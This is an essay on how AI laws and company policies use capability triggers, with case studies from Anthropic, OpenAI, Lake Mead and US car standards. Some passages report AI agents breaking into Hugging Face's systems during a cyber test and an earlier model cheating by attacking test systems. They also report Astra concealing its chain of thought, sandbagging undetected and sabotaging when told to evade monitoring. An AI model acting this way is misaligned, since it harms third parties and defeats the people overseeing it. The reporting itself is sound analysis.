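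California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies on a scheduled review. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

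The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible tests for any trigger, and compute and revenue meet them better than capability scores do, because a developer can plan its compute but can only guess how capable the finished model will be.

Under SB 53, the department cannot change the definitions itself, so the legislature has to pass an amendment. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 keeps elected legislators in control of who has to comply, but changes take longer. If the department recommends a change in January and the legislature passes it that autumn, the change might take effect a year after the recommendation.

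Neither the EU's threshold nor California's appears to have changed since the laws were adopted. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept the Commission's power over its threshold, and there is no mention of a change to the number in their recitals. California's first recommendations are not yet due. So far, these provisions show that legislators will accept a power or duty to reconsider a threshold, but it is not yet clear whether anyone will act on it in time.

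The United States briefly had a threshold that moved without an official decision. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to many countries. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, so the control would loosen whenever somebody released a better open model.

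The reasoning is sound, since an export ban achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free. But the formula could only loosen the rule, because nobody can take back published weights. It also let outsiders move the threshold. A foreign company could have freed American developers from the control by publishing a strong model, even a dangerous one. A drafter who copies this idea also has to define "less powerful", because an open model might match a closed one on a test despite using a tenth of the compute.

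The formula was never properly tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the whole framework. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, and did not object to the moving threshold. The episode shows that an automatic rule lasts only as long as the law or regulation that contains it. A new administration can withdraw an agency's rule much more easily than it can repeal a statute.

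### Why few American programmes plan to adapt

Governments promise to review their rules much more often than they review them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had committed in advance to re-evaluate a policy and had systematically sought new evidence for the re-evaluation. They examined 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Five qualified, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

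More than half of the 32 programmes failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they had not led to substantive changes in rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. A few other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence about the rules' effects. Several gathered evidence but did not use it to change rules. For example, a highway safety programme produced a series of evaluations, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

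McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons. Regulators find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, and they do not want a reputation for changing their minds. Some officials said their budgets barely covered new rules. Companies and campaigners did not press for reviews even when they disliked the existing rule. The researchers speculate that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that disrupts their plans, and that campaigners fear losing if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly against richer opponents.

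The survey is good evidence that a promise to review a rule "periodically" is worth little by itself. But five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how often planned adaptation succeeds, because the cases came from an older report and informal enquiries. The survey is also 16 years old and mostly concerns reviews, not triggers.

The air quality programme shows that a promise to review standards is stronger when a statute sets a deadline people can sue to enforce. Since 1977, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for major air pollutants every five years. The agency fell behind, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Even so, the agency completed reviews of all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

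The reviews also changed what the agency measured. It first regulated all particles suspended in the air, then concentrated on those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later on those smaller than 2.5, as researchers learned which were most harmful. A formula could have tightened the limit on total particles automatically, but the agency needed reviews to learn that it should measure smaller particles instead. AI indicators go out of date much faster than air pollution measures, so a law with automatic triggers still needs regular reviews.

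In each of the five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes. McCray and colleagues also found that the push for adaptation came from outside the agencies. The two nutrition programmes had lost some of their regular funding, and after that, reviews happened only when somebody found sponsors. Someone drafting an AI law should therefore not let the regulator decide whether to hold reviews, and should consider giving the assessment to a separate body with its own budget.

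### Legal certainty and outdated rules

Companies have good reasons to want a fixed date. They have to hire staff, sign contracts and design products long before a duty begins. Testing firms need to know when customers will arrive. A fixed date also treats competitors equally and leaves officials no decision for anyone to lobby over or challenge.

However, a fixed date will come too early or too late if the forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose the legislature introduces the cyber law's expert test after 18 months, when the basic test would stop meeting its objective under steady progress. If progress is fast, developers spend nine months under a test that no longer works. If progress is slow, they pay for the expert test 18 months before it is needed.

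A trigger is worth having if *m* × *h* is greater than *K*, where *m* is the number of months by which the trigger improves the timing, *h* is the cost of each month of bad timing, and *K* is the extra cost to companies of not knowing the date. In the EU case, *m* was probably close to zero, so even a small *K* justified the fixed date. In the cyber law, *m* could be nine months or more, and *h* could be very large if a bad test leads to a successful attack on a hospital.

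Drafters can also reduce *K*. Companies need to know what they will have to do, and a staged rule can set that out years in advance. If the regulator publishes every test score, companies can see the trigger approaching, much as borrowers watch inflation before a central bank raises interest rates. A guaranteed notice period then gives them time to finish preparing. Only the date remains uncertain, and frontier AI companies probably know more about that than the regulator does.

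For a small business that uses AI to sort job applications, however, a fixed date with a scheduled review works better than a trigger the business would have to monitor. Such a business does not keep track of capability tests, the harm builds slowly, and people can correct many of the mistakes.

### A trigger clause for the cyber law

The legal forms work best together. The table shows how a legislature might use them to introduce the expert test. The periods are illustrative.

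| Provision | Content | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An independent body tests the best models every month and publishes each score within two weeks. | The regulator controls both the evidence and the decision. |
| Decision | The regulator has four weeks to confirm or reject a score of 4 or more. It may reject the score only for a stated error in the test. | Officials wait for one more result. |
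| Default | If the regulator does not decide in time, the score counts as confirmed. | Inaction keeps the old rule in place. |
| Notice | The expert test becomes compulsory six weeks after confirmation. | Companies have no time to prepare. |
| Older models | Developers have 12 months to pass the test or withdraw models they still control. | Developers rush to release models before the trigger. |
| Technical changes | The regulator may replace the test and convert the trigger to the new scale, subject to a veto by the legislature. | The test goes out of date. |
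| Review | A separate panel reports every year on whether the law measures the right danger, and the legislature must vote on its recommendations within three months. | Nobody reads the report. |

The first four provisions take about 12 weeks from test to new requirement, which matches the three-month lead time in the cyber law. Because the regulator has very little discretion, the change is predictable, and a company that goes to court can argue only about whether the test contained an error.

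Ministers will probably ask for a power to postpone the change in an emergency. Granting one is reasonable if they can use it only once per trigger, for no more than two months, and have to publish their reasons. But the legislature then has to include those two months in the lead time, which under fast progress lowers the first trigger from 4 to about 2.5. If a judge may also suspend the new test for six months while hearing a challenge, the trigger has to be even lower, or the law has to keep a temporary safeguard in force until the judge decides.

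## What happened when agreed triggers were reached

A trigger clause works only if people still follow it once it becomes inconvenient. Four sets of rules have reached that point. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote one as a voluntary company policy. The US government wrote the other two, one to divide the Colorado River's water and one to limit car emissions.

### Anthropic's first trigger

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a stated level of ability. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause development and deployment.

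The main trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with modest skills and resources to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. It could no longer argue convincingly that its models lacked this ability, though it had not established that they had it. The most important new safeguards were classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build them. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of releasing the next model.

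Anthropic also loosened some of its rules. The original policy required a safety margin so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. The margin was a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because it could not predict abilities that precisely, and extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

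Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The last change came in May 2025, the month of the activation. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that the weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from theft. That is a fair argument, but few regulators would let a company change a standard in the month it had to meet it.

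### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons.

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether its models had reached the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could still add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it could not use such evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

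The next reason was that governments moved slowly, though Anthropic had hoped they would respond as models crossed the thresholds. The United States prioritized competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the later levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security level 5 is out of reach for now. Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that paused for the years it might take to reach that level would fall far behind.

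Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep its ASL-3 protections against weapons. Stronger protection of model weights, roughly RAND's level 4, is now only a recommendation. The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which publicly lists nonbinding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months, some with outside review.

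Anthropic was also close to reaching another trigger in the old policy. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, so it still did some of what the threshold would have required, but it was no longer obliged to make the case.

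Critics see the episode as proof that such promises do not bind, since a company that can rewrite its policy whenever it likes has told the public only what it currently intends. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replies that the old promise had begun to do harm. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, summarises his argument that a company has a strong reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to stop work. Without that requirement, he argues, the company can describe the risk honestly.

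Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not honour. They still think the change makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They also worry that other companies, 11 of which have adopted similar frameworks, will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

The defence is convincing about the incentive, which would affect any company that judges its own models, but it supports giving the judgement to somebody else as much as it supports removing the penalty. The critics are right that the promise did not bind. Anthropic carried out the response it could manage, but withdrew the one it couldn't before having to act on it.

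### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 a narrow clause allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

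The argument for letting companies out of a commitment to stop if others continue is that when a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the danger hardly falls and the careful company loses its influence. But this means a single careless company can release all the others. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of complying, all five comply only 59% of the time.

| Policy | Starting point | What changes it | If the facts about rivals are unclear |
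|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Strict | An extreme emergency | Stay strict |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strict | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Stay strict |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strict | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Stay strict |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Lighter | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every relevant rival has strong safeguards | Stay lighter |

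The last column matters most because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can argue the same about its own.

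OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Before relaxing its requirements, the company must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

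In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy instead of using its escape clause. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Changing the policy in advance was more open than waiting for a crisis and then invoking the exception, but it meant that outsiders never saw whether the clause's conditions would have constrained the company.

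### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The most demanding threshold still in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has redefined it several times:

| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that does all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
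| February 2026 | One level: a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, not just that researchers must be twice as productive |
| July 2026 | Not met if the overall pace is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its usual pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but under the July change Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to identify the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. The revision fits that purpose better, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have made the same edit.

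The evidence was ambiguous again. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly designed survey about the use of the company's models. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

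Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later estimate for October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The threshold is two and plausible values range from 1.3 to 3, so people can honestly disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic's own position changed in about two weeks. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

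Deciding based on expected progress is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, that research is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic did not allow METR to publish the forecasts it had seen. The disclosure was also easy to miss, since it came in a stock-market filing and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be punished for misleading investors, so Anthropic may have disclosed the decision more because of securities law than because of its safety policy.

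Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. In response, it plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' goals and behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways round its own safeguards. Some of this work was under way before November. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October Anthropic completed an automated system for attacking its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead probably does not apply, because its competitors are too close behind.

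Anthropic's chief executive nevertheless announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up highly restricted computing clusters. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

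Anthropic did not present the delay as a response to the threshold, and said that no safety incident had prompted it. The policy in force since July allows for such a step, stating that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise. However, others cannot rely on it much, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it.

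In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry has to slow down. The Associated Press reports that he wants laws blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. These restrictions are close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but would apply to every company. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic was required by its own logic to push harder for regulation.

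### OpenAI's Critical designation

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
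|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High, the level below Critical |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it was certain. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights and constant monitoring of its actions. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

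The confirmation relied on expert judgement as well as scores. Astra got 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 recent flaws that the model was less likely to have seen in training. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system in expert-led tests. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. Astra's later success on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network is consistent with that decision.

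OpenAI did less in August than its framework called for, at least on a plain reading. The April 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. This was consistent with the text if those controls were the Critical standard and if the halt did not apply until OpenAI had confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI's announcements describe the controls but do not give a separate standard that outsiders could check them against.

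It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but after the incident OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back certain large training runs for longer. Because of this accident, OpenAI had already had to do some of the work that the trigger was meant to require.

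Before a release, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra met this requirement and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own systems.

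In tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped it. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

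OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and this safeguard became weaker with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls these notes better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. A stage of a rule that depends on monitoring may therefore offer less protection just when a more capable model triggers it.

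The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI could move that fast because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each model since February. Its first Critical model came only about seven months after its first High one, so a company that waited for the High rating and then needed a year to prepare would not have been ready.

### Lake Mead and the Colorado River

The rules for sharing the Colorado River's water use a trigger that anyone can check, the forecast level of Lake Mead. This reservoir behind the Hoover Dam stores water for Arizona, Nevada, California and Mexico. In 2007, after several years of drought, the federal government adopted guidelines that cut deliveries to Arizona and Nevada as the lake falls. Each August, officials forecast the lake's level for 1 January, and the forecast determines the next year's cuts. In 2019 the states agreed to further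 cuts, which start at a higher lake level and include California.

| Forecast level, in feet above sea level | Cuts under the 2007 guidelines | Total with the 2019 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | None | 200,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 333,000 | 533,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,050 | 417,000 | 617,000 to 1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 |

The cuts are in acre-feet a year and leave out Mexico's, which separate agreements set. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.

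The lake fell below 1,075 feet in the summers of 2015 and 2016, but no shortage followed, because the forecasts for January were above that level. In August 2021 the forecast was below it for the first time. The government declared a shortage, and in January 2022 Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of its share, while Nevada lost 21,000. Farmers in central Arizona bore much of the loss. Nobody had to negotiate over whether the trigger had been met or who would give up how much, and the users had more than four months' notice.

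However, the cuts were too small. In an ordinary year, water use by Mexico and the states below the dam, plus evaporation, exceeded the lake's inflow by roughly 1.2 million acre-feet. Even the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines covered less than half of that gap. The negotiators had based the cuts on what the states would accept rather than on what would stabilise the lake in a long drought.

In June 2022, less than a year after the first shortage declaration, the head of the federal Bureau of Reclamation told the states they needed to save another two to four million acre-feet the following year. This was four to eight times the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines. The states missed the 60-day deadline for a plan. In May 2023, after an unusually wet winter had eased the pressure, Arizona, California and Nevada agreed to save three million acre-feet by the end of 2026. The federal government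 would pay for 2.3 million of that.

The cuts also eased as planned. They had deepened for 2023, when the forecast was lower, but returned to the first shortage level for 2024 as the lake recovered. The guidelines had already set out this change, so Arizona did not have to campaign for it.

The guidelines expire at the end of 2026. Their triggers had worked for nearly two decades, but the seven states that share the river still disagreed about who should bear the next round of cuts. The upstream states resisted mandatory cuts of their own, while the downstream states wanted everyone to share the losses. The states missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026 for agreeing on new guidelines. In January 2026, the government published a draft with several alternatives so that it would have something to adopt if the states failed to agree.

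### The review of US car standards

The US car standards relied on a scheduled review. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on greenhouse gases from cars up to model year 2025. Because nobody could be sure what technology would cost a decade later, it promised to decide by 1 April 2018 whether the limits for model years 2022 to 2025 were still "appropriate". It listed the factors it would consider, including cost, safety and the state of technology. If the limits were not appropriate, it would start work on new ones, which could be stricter or looser.

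The EPA and its partners published a long technical assessment in July 2016. On 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office and more than 14 months before the deadline, the agency decided that the limits were appropriate. The new administration reopened the question in March. In April 2018 the EPA concluded that the limits were too strict.

The change of government explains the reversal better than the evidence does, although some of the evidence had changed. The EPA pointed to cheaper fuel and weaker demand for electric cars than it had expected in 2012. But it had many factors to consider and no rule for weighing them, so it could have found the standards "appropriate" or not.

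States and environmental groups challenged the 2018 decision in court, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2019 because the old limits were still in force and the decision only began the process of replacing them. That process ended in March 2020 with rules that tightened the limits by about 1.5% a year instead of roughly 5%. Between the decision and the new rules, four carmakers agreed with California on limits stricter than those the federal government wanted, partly to avoid building different cars for different states.

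The EPA tightened the limits again in December 2021 and set new ones in 2024 for model years up to 2032. In February 2026 it repealed all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, along with the scientific finding they depended on. Carmakers plan a model years ahead, so a review that reopened the rule after each election may have been worse for them than a mediocre limit that did not change.

### Ambiguity, pressure and preparation

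These cases differ most clearly in how people interpreted the trigger. Nobody seriously disputed the level of Lake Mead. The car standards depended on one word, which officials interpreted in opposite ways within 15 months. The AI thresholds fall in between because they rest on measurements, but the meaning of those measurements depends on words such as "many" and "dramatic".

When the results were unclear, both AI companies acted as if they had crossed the threshold. This is encouraging, but the consequences were tolerable for both, since Anthropic could still sell its models under ASL-3 and Astra came out within a month. The incentive Karnofsky described to find that a threshold has not been met is much stronger when the response is a pause of several years.

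The Colorado River states strengthened their response under pressure, adding to their cuts in 2019 and again in 2023, because all the lake's users would suffer if it ran too low and the government paid for much of the saving. Anthropic, by contrast, would have borne the burden of a pause alone while its competitors benefited. The car standards became looser or stricter depending on who held office. These four cases suggest, but cannot prove, that people more readily keep promises that require sacrifice when the others at risk have to contribute too.

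In three cases, a trigger promptly led to a response that people had already prepared: ASL-3, the controls on Astra, and the first Lake Mead shortage. These successes are limited evidence that triggers are reliable enough for a staged rule. In the earlier comparison, a staged rule did better than the middle rule only if its trigger failed less than a quarter of the time, and a trigger that failed a quarter of the time would still work three times in a row 42% of the time. Lake Mead also fell over many years, so only the two AI cases are evidence of how triggers work when progress is fast.

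Preparation worked better for the next stage than for later ones. Anthropic built its classifiers for ASL-3 but never fully defined ASL-4. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards from one High model to the next, and was ready for Critical within weeks. In 2020, Nevada finished a pumping station that can draw water from Lake Mead even if the lake falls too low for the dam to release any. But the states had no agreed plan when the government asked for two to four million acre-feet. In each case, people prepared for a response that they could describe and pay for. They ended up renegotiating the later stages, which had neither a design nor a budget.

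## Which requirements to fix, which to stage and how to prepare for failure

A single AI law may require developers to report accidents, protect their model weights and limit what users can do with a model. These duties need different designs, so a drafter should check separately whether each one meets the conditions for staging.

### Four questions for each requirement

Drafters should first ask whether people could undo the harm and how fast it would spread. Kolt and colleagues explain that when harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early usually just adds up. Suppose the number of water plants affected by a fault in an AI system doubles each week. After four weeks, sixteen times as many plants have the fault, but four weeks of extra checks cost only four times as much as one week.

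Next, they should compare how much warning they would get with how long the response would take. If the response would take longer, the rule has to start strict, or somebody has to do the slow part of the work in advance.

Somebody also needs the power and the motive to act on the signal. A developer can restrict its own model within hours but loses sales by doing so. A regulator has less to lose but may be unable to check the developer's claims. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise in which a US company told the government that it had reached artificial general intelligence. The participants had to judge whether such claims were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond. A real government would lose part of its lead time debating whether the claim was true unless it had agreed beforehand who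 would check it.

Finally, drafters should estimate how much harm a rule would do if it were too light and if it were too strict. As with false alarms and late triggers, the more unequal the two harms are, the less the forecast matters. If a rule that is too light would do fifty times as much harm as one that is needlessly strict, the strict rule is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%, so people with very different forecasts can support it.

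A drafter can then work down this table and stop at the first row that fits:

| Answers | Design |
|---|---|
| The strict version is cheap, whatever happens | Fix it at the strict level from the first day |
| The harm builds slowly and people can undo most of it | Fix a moderate level, with a review date and redress for victims |
| The harm is fast or permanent, the signal comes in time, and somebody will act on it | Stage the rule |
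| The harm is fast or permanent, but the signal comes too late or nobody will act on it | Start strict, and relax the rule if evidence allows |

### Four requirements sorted

**Incident reporting** fits the first row. A regulator could easily stage it, for example by shortening the reporting deadline as models improve, but reports are cheap, so there is little reason to wait. Staged rules may also need these reports as signposts.

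California's SB 53 already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But it is difficult to decide what counts as an incident. The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because it focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). A model can therefore hack another company without triggering the duty to report.

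The EU's reporting duty has important limits too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless officials interpret the law with its purpose in mind. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap in its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The deadline can therefore stay fixed, but the definition of an incident needs regular review and should include near misses.

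**Protection of model weights** belongs in more than one row because the safeguards differ so much in cost and lead time. The basic ones cost little compared with the harm from a theft, so they belong in the first row. A test of dangerous abilities could give enough warning to make improvements that take a few months, but not to reach level 5 security. Requiring level 5 from the start, however, would come close to banning powerful online models. The law should therefore require the slow work toward level 5 now and stage the rest. Developers already want to keep their weights from competitors, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a foreign state, since much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people.

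**Accuracy and bias rules for hiring systems** fit the second row. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant and correct the software. However, hiring mistakes are harder to undo when many employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants. If the programs are unrelated, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, as many as 3% of good applicants might be. Kolt and colleagues warn that small defects in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it, so reviewers should check how many employers share a model as well as how accurate it is.

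The review also needs results from real use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool made by Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hiring program could fail in the same way if applicants differ from those in its test set.

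**Safeguards on models with strong cyber abilities** are the best candidate for staging. Testers can measure these abilities before release, and OpenAI strengthened its controls within weeks. Powerful people outside the AI companies also have a motive to act. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Claude Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws prompted an urgent meeting on 7 April 2026 between bank heads, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

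If the safeguards are too light, criminals can use the model to attack hospitals, but if they are too strict, hospitals can't use it to find their own security flaws. The stages should therefore control who gets access as well as what the model will do, and defenders should get access before the general public.

| Requirement | Can people undo the harm? | Does the signal come in time? | Who can act, and do they want to? | Which error costs more? | Design |
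|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Often not, if a missed warning leads to a worse incident | The reports are the signal | Developers can, but may prefer silence | Too light | Fixed and strict, with regular review of what counts |
| Protection of weights | No | Yes for quick upgrades, no for level 5 | Developers can, but others bear much of the harm | Too light, for the most able models | Fixed minimum, early work on slow measures, then stages |
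| Accuracy and bias in hiring | Mostly | Usually | Employers can, but rejected applicants rarely see the evidence | Roughly equal | Fixed, with scheduled review and redress |
| Safeguards on strong cyber models | Partly | Yes, if testing comes before release | Developers and regulators can, and banks will press them | Too light, but strict rules also hurt defenders | Staged in both directions |

These answers are judgements, and some will change. If people start using hiring software to choose staff for nuclear plants, for example, mistakes could become much harder to undo.

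### A minimum, stages and a default

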